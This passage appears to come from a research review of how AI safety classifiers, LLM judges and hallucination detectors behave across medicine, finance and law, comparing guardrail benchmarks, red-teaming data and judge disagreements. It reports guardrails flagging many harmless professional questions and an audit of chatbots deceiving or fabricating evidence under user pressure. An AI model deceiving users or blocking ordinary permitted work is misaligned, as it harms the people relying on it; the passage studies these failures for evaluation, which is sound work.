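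Researchers can still test whether a classifier applies a given policy consistently. They can reword the policy, as Weng and colleagues did, or take a rule that both the medical and financial policies contain, such as a ban on disclosing customer data, and check whether the classifier catches equally clear breaches of it in both kinds of text. A company that wants to compare domains could score all its conversations against one common policy, while using each domain's own policy to decide what the product blocks.

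### Changing the judge or the evidence it needs

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) studied how the choices that a fixed policy leaves open affect an audit of deception by chatbots. A language model played the user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and a judge checked each conversation against ten criteria, such as whether the chatbot had fabricated evidence. A conversation complied only if it met every criterion that applied. In the baseline, with GPT-5.5 as judge, 82% complied.

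| What changed | Same conversations? | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated scoring) | Yes | 81% to 83% |
| Nothing (new conversations) | No | 82% to 87% |
| Judge | Yes | 80% to 95% |
| Evidence needed to find a violation | Yes | about 80% to over 90% |
| Model playing the user | No | 82% to over 90% |
| Type of pressure from the user | No | 77% to 87% |

The content stayed fixed only when the judge or the required evidence varied, so only those two ranges must come from the measurement method. Differences between kinds of pressure may be real, with GPT-5.5 deceiving more under some than others.

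As judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 found similar shares of the 120 conversations compliant (82% and 80%), but they disagreed on 26 of them. Of the 36 conversations that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 10. Each flagged a dozen or so that the other passed, so neither judge is simply stricter. Claude Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user's pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. The two judges therefore seem to measure somewhat different things, and adjusting the threshold would not make them equivalent. If legal conversations contained more factual errors and medical ones more concessions, the choice of judge could decide which domain looked worse.

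Fogliato and colleagues also had three judges score conversations with three chatbots:

| Chatbot | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge lowered the first chatbot's result by 2 points and raised the second's by 33. A correction calculated from one chatbot's text would therefore fail on the other's, and the same could happen between domains.

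The most influential choice varied across three other concepts. In crisis response, the worst way of eliciting a reply gave a rate that differed by more than 30 points from the rate for a naturalistic mixture. Changing the scoring rule so that a conversation failed only if it violated most of the applicable criteria changed the rate by 8 points. Disability representation followed the same pattern with smaller differences. For inference of sensitive attributes, such as guessing a user's religion, no choice moved the overall rate by more than about 6 points, although rates for individual criteria ranged from 0% to 50%. Different ways of eliciting replies produce different replies, so the 30-point difference in crisis response is not evidence that the judge is unreliable about crises.

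The scoring rule can create a difference between domains without any help from the judge. If each of k applicable criteria has an independent false alarm rate of α, the chance of wrongly failing a harmless conversation is

1 − (1 − α)^k

If each criterion has a 2% false-alarm rate (α) and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% with four criteria and 18% with ten. The number of criteria that apply can vary by product. For example, a criterion about tool use applies only if the chatbot has tools. If more criteria applied to a hospital product than to a bank product, the hospital product would produce more false alarms, even if the judge applied each criterion identically to both.

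Operators change these settings in ordinary use. MagicSchool, an education company, replaced some judge models, softened its rubrics and required several runs to agree before raising a flag. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that these changes removed 99% of confirmed false alarms and raised precision from 0.6% to 49%, while the system still caught every case in a test set of extreme failures. If a company tuned only its healthcare product this way, a later comparison with its banking product would mostly reflect the tuning.

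### Rating scales with a floor and a ceiling

Many judges rate texts on a short scale, and the ends of the scale can make a fair judge look biased between domains. Suppose a judge rates severity from 1 to 5 and is one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time. Texts that should get a 3 average 3.0. Texts that should get a 5 cannot be rated higher, so they average 4.8, and texts that should get a 1 average 1.2. If most hospital texts should get a 5 and most bank texts a 1, the judge will seem to understate severity in hospital texts and overstate it in bank texts, even though it treats equally severe texts the same way. Comparing texts that should get the same rating avoids this error.

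A judge that avoids one end of the scale can reverse which of two groups of texts scores higher. Suppose the correct scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1 for four hospital texts, and 0, 0, 0 and 2 for four bank texts. The hospital's average is higher, at 0.75 against 0.50. A judge that gives 1 instead of 0, but is otherwise correct, would average 1.00 for the hospital and 1.25 for the bank.

*CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to form one-sided emotional attachments to them. Each preregistered comparison subtracted the score in a control condition from the score in a test condition. Two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But in one set of 24 comparisons, the first judge's scores gave 22 significant differences and the second's only 12. The difference was negative once with the first judge and eight times with the second. The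 second judge rarely gave a 0, instead rating replies that kept a proper distance as neutral. This raised the control scores and left less room for a difference, most of all for the chatbots with the lowest control scores.

Researchers can check whether a floor or ceiling fully explains a shift by looking at scores away from that limit. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores influence a judge's new ones. The downward shifts were larger for texts that already scored near the maximum of 5, as a ceiling would predict. But the average shift away from the ceiling was still −0.23, with an interval from −0.34 to −0.10, so the ceiling could not be the whole cause.

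Judges also tend to avoid both ends of the rating scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) studies this tendency in clinical scoring, where errors at the extremes matter most for screening decisions. A distress classifier with the same tendency would understate the most serious cases in every domain, so a domain with many such cases would look safer than it is.

The rating scale also affects scores. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), language models graded the same answers on different numerical scales. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, 51% of scores differed by more than 10 points between scales, compared with 17% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, although the two models' AUROCs were close, at 0.916 and 0.930. If a hospital uses ratings from 1 to 5 and a bank uses ratings from 0 to 100, a simple conversion may not make the ratings comparable.

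### The same violation in three settings

None of these experiments changes only the domain. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* comes closest, because it covers hiring, lending and medical triage, but it changes the applicant's name within each area. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would put the same violation, at the same severity, into medical, financial and legal settings and compare a classifier's scores.

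In one scenario, a hospital receptionist, a bank clerk and a paralegal might each ask a chatbot to open a former partner's file. Each admits to having no permission and wants to keep the request secret. In a distress scenario, a patient, a borrower and a defendant could write in similar words that they have not slept for a week and see no way out.

Each version would need at least two wordings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that the models' ratings then resembled human ratings less. A score might therefore change between the hospital and bank versions only because the wording changed. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing two hospital wordings and then subtract it, much as Weng and colleagues subtract the differences between identical runs. By Weng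 and colleagues' formula, if 5% of verdicts change anyway, detecting an extra 5 percentage points takes about 185 scenarios, and an extra 3 takes about 477.

Researchers need to check scenarios written by a language model. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a Turkish and English dataset in which a length setting cut some generated answers down to a few words. The faulty answers produced a 32-point difference between the two languages, and that difference passed statistical tests. Medical scenarios that were longer than legal ones could mislead researchers in the same way.

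Researchers should also include clearly harmless texts and clear violations in each setting, and check that the scores separate them. Judges in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When the judges also received the right answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. If a classifier separates the clear cases well in medicine but poorly in law, its scale differs between the two fields, regardless of how it scores harder cases.

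The design covers only problems that exist in every setting, so it could not include the misuse of financial haircuts, which has no close medical equivalent. The setting can also be part of what makes a problem severe, as access to tablets is for suicide risk. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) warns about features that reflect both the construct and the bias. Removing their influence can make a good judge worse while the usual diagnostics improve.

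The main weakness is that experts must agree that the severity is equal. Annotators could compare two wordings of a rule point by point, but they have no such checklist for deciding whether opening someone's medical file is as serious as opening their bank statements, and a doctor and a banker may reasonably disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that many items have more than one reasonable rating, and that forcing raters to choose one hides this. Experts from all three fields could instead mark every rating they would accept for each version.

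The experts' disagreement limits what the experiment can show. Suppose the classifier's score rises by 0.1 for each point of severity, and the medical version could be up to half a point more severe than the financial one and still fit the experts' acceptable ratings. Unequal severity could then explain a gap of up to 0.05 between the two scores. A gap of 0.20 would be strong evidence that the classifier treats the settings differently, but a gap of 0.04 would not.

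## Policy-violation classifiers compared in finance, medicine and law

Three studies have run existing policy-violation classifiers, usually called guardrails, on labelled texts from at least one of these fields. None matches texts on severity, so none directly tests whether a classifier's scores mean the same thing in each field. The studies report F1, recall and false positives, which can all differ between fields even when the meaning of the scores does not. But together they cover more than twenty classifiers, and comparing classifiers on the same texts helps narrow down why results differ between fields.

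Choi and colleagues built ExpGuardTest, which covers finance, medicine and law. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark also known as GuardSet-X, tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including finance and law but not healthcare. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Bloomberg, tested four guardrails in finance only.

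| | ExpGuardTest | PolyGuard | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal items | Over 100,000 texts in eight domains | 10,400 user inputs and 7,340 system outputs |
| Who wrote the texts | GPT-4o, from lists of technical terms | Language models, from rules in official policy documents | People trying to make financial chatbots misbehave |
| Source of the reference labels | Majority of three language models, with experts checking finance | The instruction that produced each text | Majority of at least three trained annotators |

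### The same classifiers in three domains

For ExpGuardTest, GPT-4o wrote requests that misuse a technical term while avoiding openly harmful words, and harmless requests with similar vocabulary. Each cell below gives percentages for finance, medicine and law, in that order. Llama Guard comes from Meta, Aegis from NVIDIA, ShieldGemma from Google and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Classifier | F1 | Recall | False positive rate | Recall if 5% of harmless prompts are flagged |
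|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 66.3 / 41.2 / 65.9 | 49.7 / 25.2 / 48.8 | 1.8 / 0.0 / 2.4 | 70.7 / 69.5 / 74.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.7 / 72.2 / 74.2 | 71.2 / 76.3 / 71.8 | 15.2 / 36.0 / 24.5 | 52.4 / 26.0 / 27.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 / 69.1 / 67.5 | 60.4 / 60.1 / 54.0 | 4.6 / 15.6 / 7.5 | 60.6 / 39.7 / 51.6 |
| Aegis Defensive | 84.8 / 77.7 / 85.7 | 81.8 / 67.9 / 84.7 | 6.7 / 3.2 / 10.3 | 77.1 / 73.0 / 76.0 |
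| ShieldGemma | 2.4 / 38.5 / 11.8 | 1.0 / 23.9 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 62.3 / 55.0 / 47.0 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 / 81.0 / 88.0 | 75.5 / 70.0 / 80.5 | 3.9 / 2.9 / 2.8 | 77.6 / 73.0 / 84.0 |

F1 doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are missed violations or false alarms. Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 both have a lower F1 in medicine than in finance, but for opposite reasons. Llama Guard misses three quarters of the medical violations and flags none of the harmless medical prompts. Llama Guard 2 catches slightly more violations in medicine than in finance, but it also flags 36% of the harmless medical prompts. A hospital would need to lower the threshold for Llama Guard and raise it for Llama Guard 2.

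In the last column, each domain has its own threshold, set so that the classifier flags 5% of that domain's harmless prompts. Llama Guard's medical gap almost disappears with these thresholds, because it separates violations from harmless prompts about as well in medicine as in finance. At the default threshold, it flags far fewer of both in medicine. ShieldGemma's results change even more. By default it catches 1% of financial violations and 24% of medical ones, but with separate thresholds it catches 62% of financial violations, its highest rate in any domain. Its F1 of 2.4 in finance is therefore due to the default threshold, not an inability to recognise financial misconduct.

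A shifted zero point would produce this pattern of similar ranking within each domain but lower scores overall in one. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Llama Guard's was also largest in medicine, at 31.0 percentage points, compared with 21.6 in finance and 18.4 in law. Differences in base rate cannot explain this, because a little over half the prompts are violations in every domain. Lower severity could explain it, but only if both the violations and the harmless prompts were milder in medicine. The comparison is imprecise, because 5% of the harmless medical prompts is only about 19 texts.

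Llama Guard 3 has the reverse problem. Its equal recall in finance and medicine, 60%, masks worse performance in medicine, where its false positive rate is more than three times as high. When the false positive rate is held at 5%, its recall is 40% in medicine and 61% in finance.

### Different violations in each domain

The three domains in Choi and colleagues' data contain different kinds of harm. These are the shares of harmful texts in the full dataset, which includes the training set:

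| Category | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and deception | 76% | 23% | 40% |
| Criminal planning | 20% | 21% | 51% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1% | 27% | 1% |
| Violence, self-harm, sexual content, hate or harassment | 0.2% | 25% | 5% |
| Other | 3% | 4% | 3% |

ShieldGemma was designed mainly to detect the harms in the fourth row, and its recall of 1% in finance, 24% in medicine and 6% in law closely follows the figures in that row. It may not have caught those particular texts, but the match suggests that its F1 varies so much between domains because medicine has more of the harms it was built to find. Perspective API, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, which mostly target toxic language and similar content, scored below 2% F1 in every domain.

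The mix of categories may also explain part of Llama Guard's weakness in medicine. Its original policy focuses on topics such as violence, sexual content and criminal planning. If it missed every request for unqualified professional advice and caught the other 73% of medical violations at its financial rate of 49.7%, its medical recall would be 0.73 × 49.7%, or about 36%. That would account for a little over half the drop from 49.7% to 25.2%. Llama Guard 3 follows a newer list of hazards that includes specialised advice, and its recall is the same in medicine as in finance. That coverage may also cause false alarms on ordinary medical questions.

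A classifier can therefore have very different F1 scores in two domains even if it handles each kind of violation the same way in both. Evaluators could check this by reporting recall for each category within each domain. Fraud and criminal planning are common enough in all three domains for that comparison to be useful.

### When classifiers shift in opposite directions

Kang and colleagues found that WildGuard's recall falls from 77.1% in finance to 63.8% in law, while Llama Guard 2's rises from 82.8% to 86.6%. That increase seems to be evidence that something other than severity affects the scores. If legal violations were simply milder than financial ones, every invariant classifier should tend to catch fewer of them.

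But the argument assumes that one domain is milder throughout. Suppose each classifier flags every text above its own cutoff on a common severity scale, and Llama Guard 2 has the lower cutoff. The recall figures then imply these shares of violations:

| Severity | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Above both cutoffs | 77.1% | 63.8% |
| Above Llama Guard 2's cutoff only | 5.7% | 22.8% |
| Below both cutoffs | 17.2% | 13.4% |

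Law would have fewer severe violations, fewer very mild ones and more in between. That is entirely possible, and both classifiers would be invariant.

Llama Guard 2's scores are also poor evidence for comparing finance and law. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.53 in finance and 0.49 in law. PolyGuard contains roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, so the classifier must flag about 74% of the safe financial texts and 92% of the safe legal ones. It catches more legal violations because it flags nearly all legal text. Llama Guard 4 also has higher recall in law, but there it flags about two thirds of both the violations and the safe texts, which is no better than chance. These estimates come from rounded figures, but small errors would not change the conclusion.

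Apart from classifiers that flag almost nothing, only Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 have higher recall in law than in finance. The nine others with recall above 10% in finance all have lower recall in law, by 7 to 25 percentage points. This shift across most of the classifiers would be expected if PolyGuard's legal violations were milder or harder to recognise. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that receive their policy at run time, similarly treats a gap between its easier and harder levels as a real difference in difficulty because the gap appears in every model. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since classifiers trained on similar data could share a weakness in legal language.

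The order of the classifiers provides a stricter test. If each had a sharp cutoff on one severity scale, the classifier with the lower cutoff would have higher recall in every domain, whatever the mix of severe and mild cases. On ExpGuardTest, the order changes:

| Recall | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis Defensive | 81.8% | 67.9% |
| WildGuard | 75.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 71.2% | 76.3% |

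The harmless prompts show a similar contrast. Llama Guard 2 flags more than twice as many in medicine as in finance, while Aegis Defensive flags about half as many in medicine as in finance. If the cutoffs are sharp, unusual distributions of severity cannot explain why the two classifiers rank these fields in opposite order.

Real cutoffs, however, are not sharp. Suppose one invariant classifier catches 95% of severe violations and 40% of mild ones, and another catches 75% of both. The first has higher recall if 80% of the violations are severe (84% to 75%), but the second does if only 20% are (75% to 51%). The ranking of invariant classifiers can therefore change with the share of severe violations when the classifiers differ in how strongly they respond to severity.

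More plausibly, the classifiers do not share a single severity scale. Llama Guard 2's policy follows a broader list of hazards than the original Llama Guard's, and medicine contains many violations that only some lists include. A request for reckless medical advice may be serious under one policy and harmless under another. The reversal is then good evidence that the classifiers measure somewhat different things, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, treats equally severe violations of its own policy differently in medicine and finance.

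### One domain, several populations

Whether law or finance is harder for a classifier depends on the benchmark. WildGuard's F1 is higher in law than in finance on ExpGuardTest (88.0 vs. 84.8) but lower in law on PolyGuard (76.4 vs. 86.5). Aegis Defensive also does slightly better in law on ExpGuardTest but much worse on PolyGuard, where its F1 is 75.4 in finance and 52.1 in law. A general difficulty with legal language would not explain these opposite results.

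The texts differ because the benchmarks define the domains differently. Most of ExpGuardTest's legal violations probably involve fraud or criminal planning, as they do in the full dataset. PolyGuard bases its legal violations on professional rules for lawyers and courts, which cover risks such as discrimination in legal processes, fabricated evidence and fraudulent filings. Its financial rules come from five documents, including reports by the US Treasury and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Some of these rules concern unethical conduct that a general-purpose classifier might not classify as harmful.

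Recall also varies within law. WildGuard caught 52% of the PolyGuard violations based on the Florida Bar's rules, 61% for the Washington, DC, bar, 78% for Texas and 81% for the National Center for State Courts. This range of 29 percentage points is more than twice WildGuard's gap between finance and law. Some of the variation is chance, because the Texas figure is based on only about 40 violations, but the lowest and highest figures, for Florida and the National Center, are based on about 120 and 250. A law firm would learn little about its own conversations from a single recall figure for law.

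Kang and colleagues interpret the differences between domains as specialisation. For example, IBM's Granite Guardian does well in finance, education and human resources, and they suggest this may reflect training on formal business text. That is plausible, but a classifier can also appear specialised if a benchmark's rules happen to resemble the classifier's own policy. They report only yes-or-no decisions, because some commercial services do not reveal scores and there is no clear evidence that the others' scores are calibrated. Their results therefore cannot show whether a separate threshold for each domain would close the gaps, as it nearly did for Llama Guard on ExpGuardTest.

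### Missing categories and misread ones

Gehrmann and colleagues listed risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers, including disclosure of confidential information, market manipulation, trading on non-public information, and advice on what to buy or sell. The list also has a category called "social media headline risk", which covers violence, hate, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. General-purpose guardrails cover most of that category but few of the others.

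The test data came from four exercises in which security specialists, engineers and finance staff tried to make question-answering systems break these rules. Of the 10,400 inputs, 5,898 were violations. The researchers ran each guardrail with its default prompt and with an expanded prompt that described the financial categories. They also tested the guardrails on 649 ordinary business questions that experts had written and that no guardrail should flag.

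| Classifier | Recall, default prompt | Recall, expanded prompt | Ordinary questions flagged, default | Ordinary questions flagged, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

Much of the low default recall comes from gaps in what the default policy covers. With its default prompt, Llama Guard caught 1% of confidential disclosures. Its policy does not mention insider information, so a low score for such a request is correct under that policy. The bank would be wrong to read the score as a measure of violations of the bank's own rules. In Meredith's terms, a disclosure has a severity close to zero on the scale that Llama Guard measures, so a low score is not a sign of bias.

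Describing the missing categories in the prompt barely helped three of the four guardrails, so a classifier can fail to measure a category even when its prompt includes it. Recall for confidential disclosures rose from 1% to 2% for Llama Guard, from 14% to 15% for Llama Guard 3 and from 4% to 8% for Aegis. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that the models learned their original categories so thoroughly in training that new instructions had little effect.

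The expanded prompt more than tripled ShieldGemma's recall, to 35% of violations, but the classifier also flagged 33% of the ordinary questions, all of which were about finance. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 12% of the harmless inputs from the exercises, many of which were off-topic or parts of longer attacks. Its recall also rose from zero to 73% for requests such as "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a fund that tracks the American stock market. The classifier seems to have begun responding to the subject of finance itself, so in a bank its flags would do little to separate violations from ordinary questions.

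Headline risk comes closer to a test of distorted measurement, because developers already say their guardrails cover it. The next table compares the F1 scores that developers published for their own test sets with the F1 scores on Bloomberg's headline-risk inputs. Each F1 score also implies a minimum recall of F1 / (2 − F1), which is what recall would be if every flag were correct.

| Classifier | Developer's F1 | Lowest possible recall at that F1 | F1 on headline risk | Recall on headline risk, default prompt |
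|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 89% | 0.34 | 26% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.83 | 71% | 0.55 | 40% |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.76 | 61% | 0.58 | 46% |

Only about a tenth of Bloomberg's inputs belong to this category. That small share lowers F1 but not recall, so it doesn't explain why recall fell sharply for all three classifiers. Milder violations could explain some of the fall, because they are harder to detect (the spectrum effect).

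The definitions also differ. All eight combinations of guardrail and prompt missed "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", which Bloomberg counts as a headline risk. The question could embarrass a financial firm, but a policy about violence and hate does not clearly prohibit it. Both versions of Llama Guard also missed a question about where to buy a gun for self-defence at a mall, while the other guardrails flagged it. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that definitions vary, but judge from examples like these that the variation does not explain most of the decline. However, they also found that the guardrails usually caught inputs that closely matched the guardrails' original categories, such as questions about violent crime, which suggests that definitions may matter more than the researchers think.

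Annotators could distinguish between the two explanations by relabelling the headline-risk inputs under each guardrail's own policy and rating their severity. If a guardrail still missed far more of the inputs that violate its policy than of equally severe violations from general conversations, it would be measuring the same category differently in finance.

### Labels that experts checked only in finance

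All these comparisons depend on the reference labels meaning the same thing in each domain. For ExpGuardTest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max each assigned every text to one of 13 harm categories or labeled it harmless. Choi and colleagues kept a text only if at least two models chose the same category. People with banking experience, including some of the paper's authors, then checked the financial labels. They agreed very closely with the models, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. Choi and colleagues take this agreement as support for the medical and legal labels, which no expert checked.

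All three models chose the same category for 76% of the generated financial texts and 69% of the legal ones, but only 50% of the medical ones. No two models agreed on 8% of the medical texts, compared with 2% of the financial ones. Some of this disagreement is about the type of harm rather than whether a text is harmful, but it still gives reason for doubt, because the experts checked the financial texts, where the models agreed most.

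The experts also saw the models' label before choosing their own, which probably increased agreement. They marked a prompt as unsafe only if it clearly sought illegal behaviour or a way around the law. This rule works for tax evasion but does not carry over to medicine. One of the dataset's medical examples is a request for instructions on giving a nutrient enema with solutions made for intravenous use, which is dangerous but not obviously illegal. A doctor who applied the financial rule would label many texts in the professional-advice category safe, and that category makes up about a quarter of the harmful medical texts.

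Errors in the labels could explain the smaller gaps. WildGuard's recall is 75.5% in finance and 70.0% in medicine. If it caught 75.5% of actual violations in both fields, but 8% of the medical prompts labelled as violations were harmless, its measured recall in medicine would fall to about 70%, because it would flag few of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard's drop from 49.7% to 25.2% is too large for this explanation, because about half the violation labels in medicine would have to be wrong.

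PolyGuard has a different weakness, which is that its labels depend on the instruction given to a language model. The model receives a rule and is told to break it or comply with it. If it writes a weak violation, or an unsafe example when told to comply, the label is wrong. Legal rules may be harder to violate convincingly in a short request than financial ones, which would lower every classifier's recall in law. Bloomberg's labels are the most direct human judgements of the three, but its dataset has no medical or legal texts, so it can't be used to compare domains.

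### Newer guardrails

Most of the classifiers in these studies date from 2023 to 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares newer ones, including Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The company worked with NVIDIA, whose models are in the comparison, and tested the classifiers on 7,232 prompts from three general-purpose test sets. It did not divide the results by profession, although it advises buyers that recall on harms specific to their domain matters more than overall F1.

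*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests classifiers on eight sets of rules, including the American medical privacy law HIPAA and rules for cryptocurrency. Each of its 200 templates produces four combinations of a rule and a scenario, so a classifier has to use both to get all four right. LPG-4B, a guardrail that accepts custom policies, got all four right for only 1% of the templates, and its AUROC of 0.535 was barely better than chance. The results combine all eight sets because each has only 25 templates. With so few, a success rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, too wide to detect most differences between medicine and finance.

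*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) has a larger medical set of 1,800 pairs. Each pair contains a request that violates medical ethics and a legitimate one about the same condition, and both kinds average about 124 characters. A classifier cannot score well on these pairs by reacting to clinical vocabulary, since both requests contain it. Financial and legal pairs built the same way would allow a fairer comparison than ExpGuardTest or PolyGuard, provided experts from each field also rated how serious the violations were.

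## Hallucination detectors moved from one domain to another

People use the word "hallucination" for at least three problems: a claim that a given source does not support, a claim that is factually false, and a wrong answer to a test question. A detector built for one of these may detect the others poorly, even if it works the same way in every domain. Researchers who compare detectors across healthcare, finance and law therefore need to know which problem each detector and each set of reference labels covers.

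### Unsupported, false or wrong

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, judge an answer against its source. They call a claim that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and a claim that nobody could verify from the source an extrinsic one. By this standard a true statement can be a hallucination and a false one can be acceptable:

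| Claim in the answer | Source | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A usual adult dose of ibuprofen is 400 mg | A leaflet that gives no dose | No | Yes |
| Revenue was $4.1 billion | A filing that says $4.1 billion, which the company later corrected to $3.9 billion | Yes | No |
| A contract of this kind is void | A judgment that a higher court later overturned | Yes | No longer, and perhaps never in other countries |

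AWS's grounding check covers only the "Supported?" column. A hospital that wants to catch wrong doses or a law firm that wants to catch overturned judgments needs other checks as well.

Definitions of hallucination also differ by field. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, defines a medical hallucination as output that lacks support from authoritative clinical evidence and could alter a clinical decision. The survey's legal definition includes outdated information and does not require that the error matter. A harmless error in a date would therefore count as a hallucination in a legal answer but perhaps not in a medical one.

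In finance, *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) judges hallucination only by faithfulness to the supplied documents. This benchmark of Korean financial conversations counts altered numbers as hallucinations, as well as correct general knowledge that the documents do not contain. It also counts refusals to answer when the documents contain the answer, which a checker for unsupported claims would miss because a refusal makes no claim. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) adds that wrong figures in financial text often look plausible, so strict metrics that look for obvious errors underestimate the risk.

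*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports two hallucination rates for eight systems that look up legal text before answering. One is the share of answers containing a claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support, and the other counts only answers containing a contradicted claim. For one system's answers to questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the rates were 36.2% and 5.3%, so the choice of standard can change a rate about sevenfold. The exact figures are doubtful because in 5 of the 16 comparisons, the rate for contradicted claims alone is higher than the rate that should include them, which is impossible if both rates use the same labels.

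Alansari and Luqman (2026) began *HalluScore*, an Arabic benchmark, with 18 subjects, including law, but dropped law because legal rules vary too much between countries to settle on a single correct answer. They kept health and merged finance into economics. One economics question asks for Qatar's rate of value added tax in 2025, which is also a point of law, but naming the country and year removes the ambiguity. Other legal questions could be written the same way. Even then, lawyers in one country may disagree about what a court held, whereas a company's reported revenue is usually easy to look up.

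### The hallucination-neuron study

To see whether a hallucination detector works outside its training domain, researchers can train a detector in each domain and test each one in all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. Cells on the diagonal show how well a detector performs in the domain it was trained in, and the rest show how well it performs in other domains.

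Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, built such matrices for detectors that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. A neuron, in this sense, is one of the many small units that compute the model's output. For each neuron, they calculated

contribution = activation × size of the neuron's outgoing weights

where the activation is how strongly the neuron responds, and the outgoing weights determine how far that response affects later steps. A logistic regression then predicted from these contributions whether the model's answer was wrong. A penalty in the regression removed most neurons, and researchers call the small set that remains, usually under 0.1% of the total, "hallucination neurons".

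Vaddi and Vaddi used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and took 1,000 questions from each of six domains, none of them medical. The table gives the mean AUROC across the five models, with each domain's answer format in brackets.

| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (free text) | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
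| Law (five options) | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance (three labels) | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science (four options) | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality (two labels) | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code (two labels) | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Detectors scored an average of 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains, where 0.5 is chance. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.160 to 0.294, and did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. A detector trained on law scored 0.556 on finance, and one trained on finance scored 0.595 on law.

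These averages hide large differences between models. The AUROC for transfer from law to finance ranged from 0.406 in Nemotron-Mini-4B to 0.707 in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 150 transfers in the five matrices, 42 fell below 0.5, meaning wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones. The lowest, from code to morality in Nemotron, was 0.210. Some of the results below 0.5 are probably due to chance, but 0.210 is low enough to suggest that the detector's signal had reversed.

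Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own hallucination neurons and that operators need to retrain such detectors for every domain.

### Domain or task format?

In the finance task, the model has to classify a piece of financial text as positive, negative or neutral. A wrong answer misjudges the tone, which is very different from inventing a revenue figure. In the legal task, the model has to pick the right holding from five. Neither task resembles a chatbot's reply to a client, and moving a detector between them changes the format of the task as well as the domain.

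Transfer between law and science is by far the best, at about 0.7 in each direction, and these are the only domains with multiple-choice questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that legal and scientific questions both require structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the detectors learned what happens inside a model when it picks the wrong option from a list. Transfer between morality and code is poor even though they also share a format, but this is weak evidence against the simpler explanation because the code detector hardly works even on code.

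The test sets were also small, ranging from 26 to 264 answers. On Llama's 26 moral judgments, the detector trained on general knowledge scored 0.876, higher than the 0.805 of the detector trained on moral judgments. The results within domains are uncertain too. Llama's finance detector has an AUROC of 0.890 in the matrix but 0.662 in a separate robustness check (95% interval 0.529 to 0.777). Across the five models, the finance detectors average 0.811 in the matrix and 0.737 in the check. Detectors trained on law still do much worse on finance, but the gap may be smaller than it appears in the matrix.

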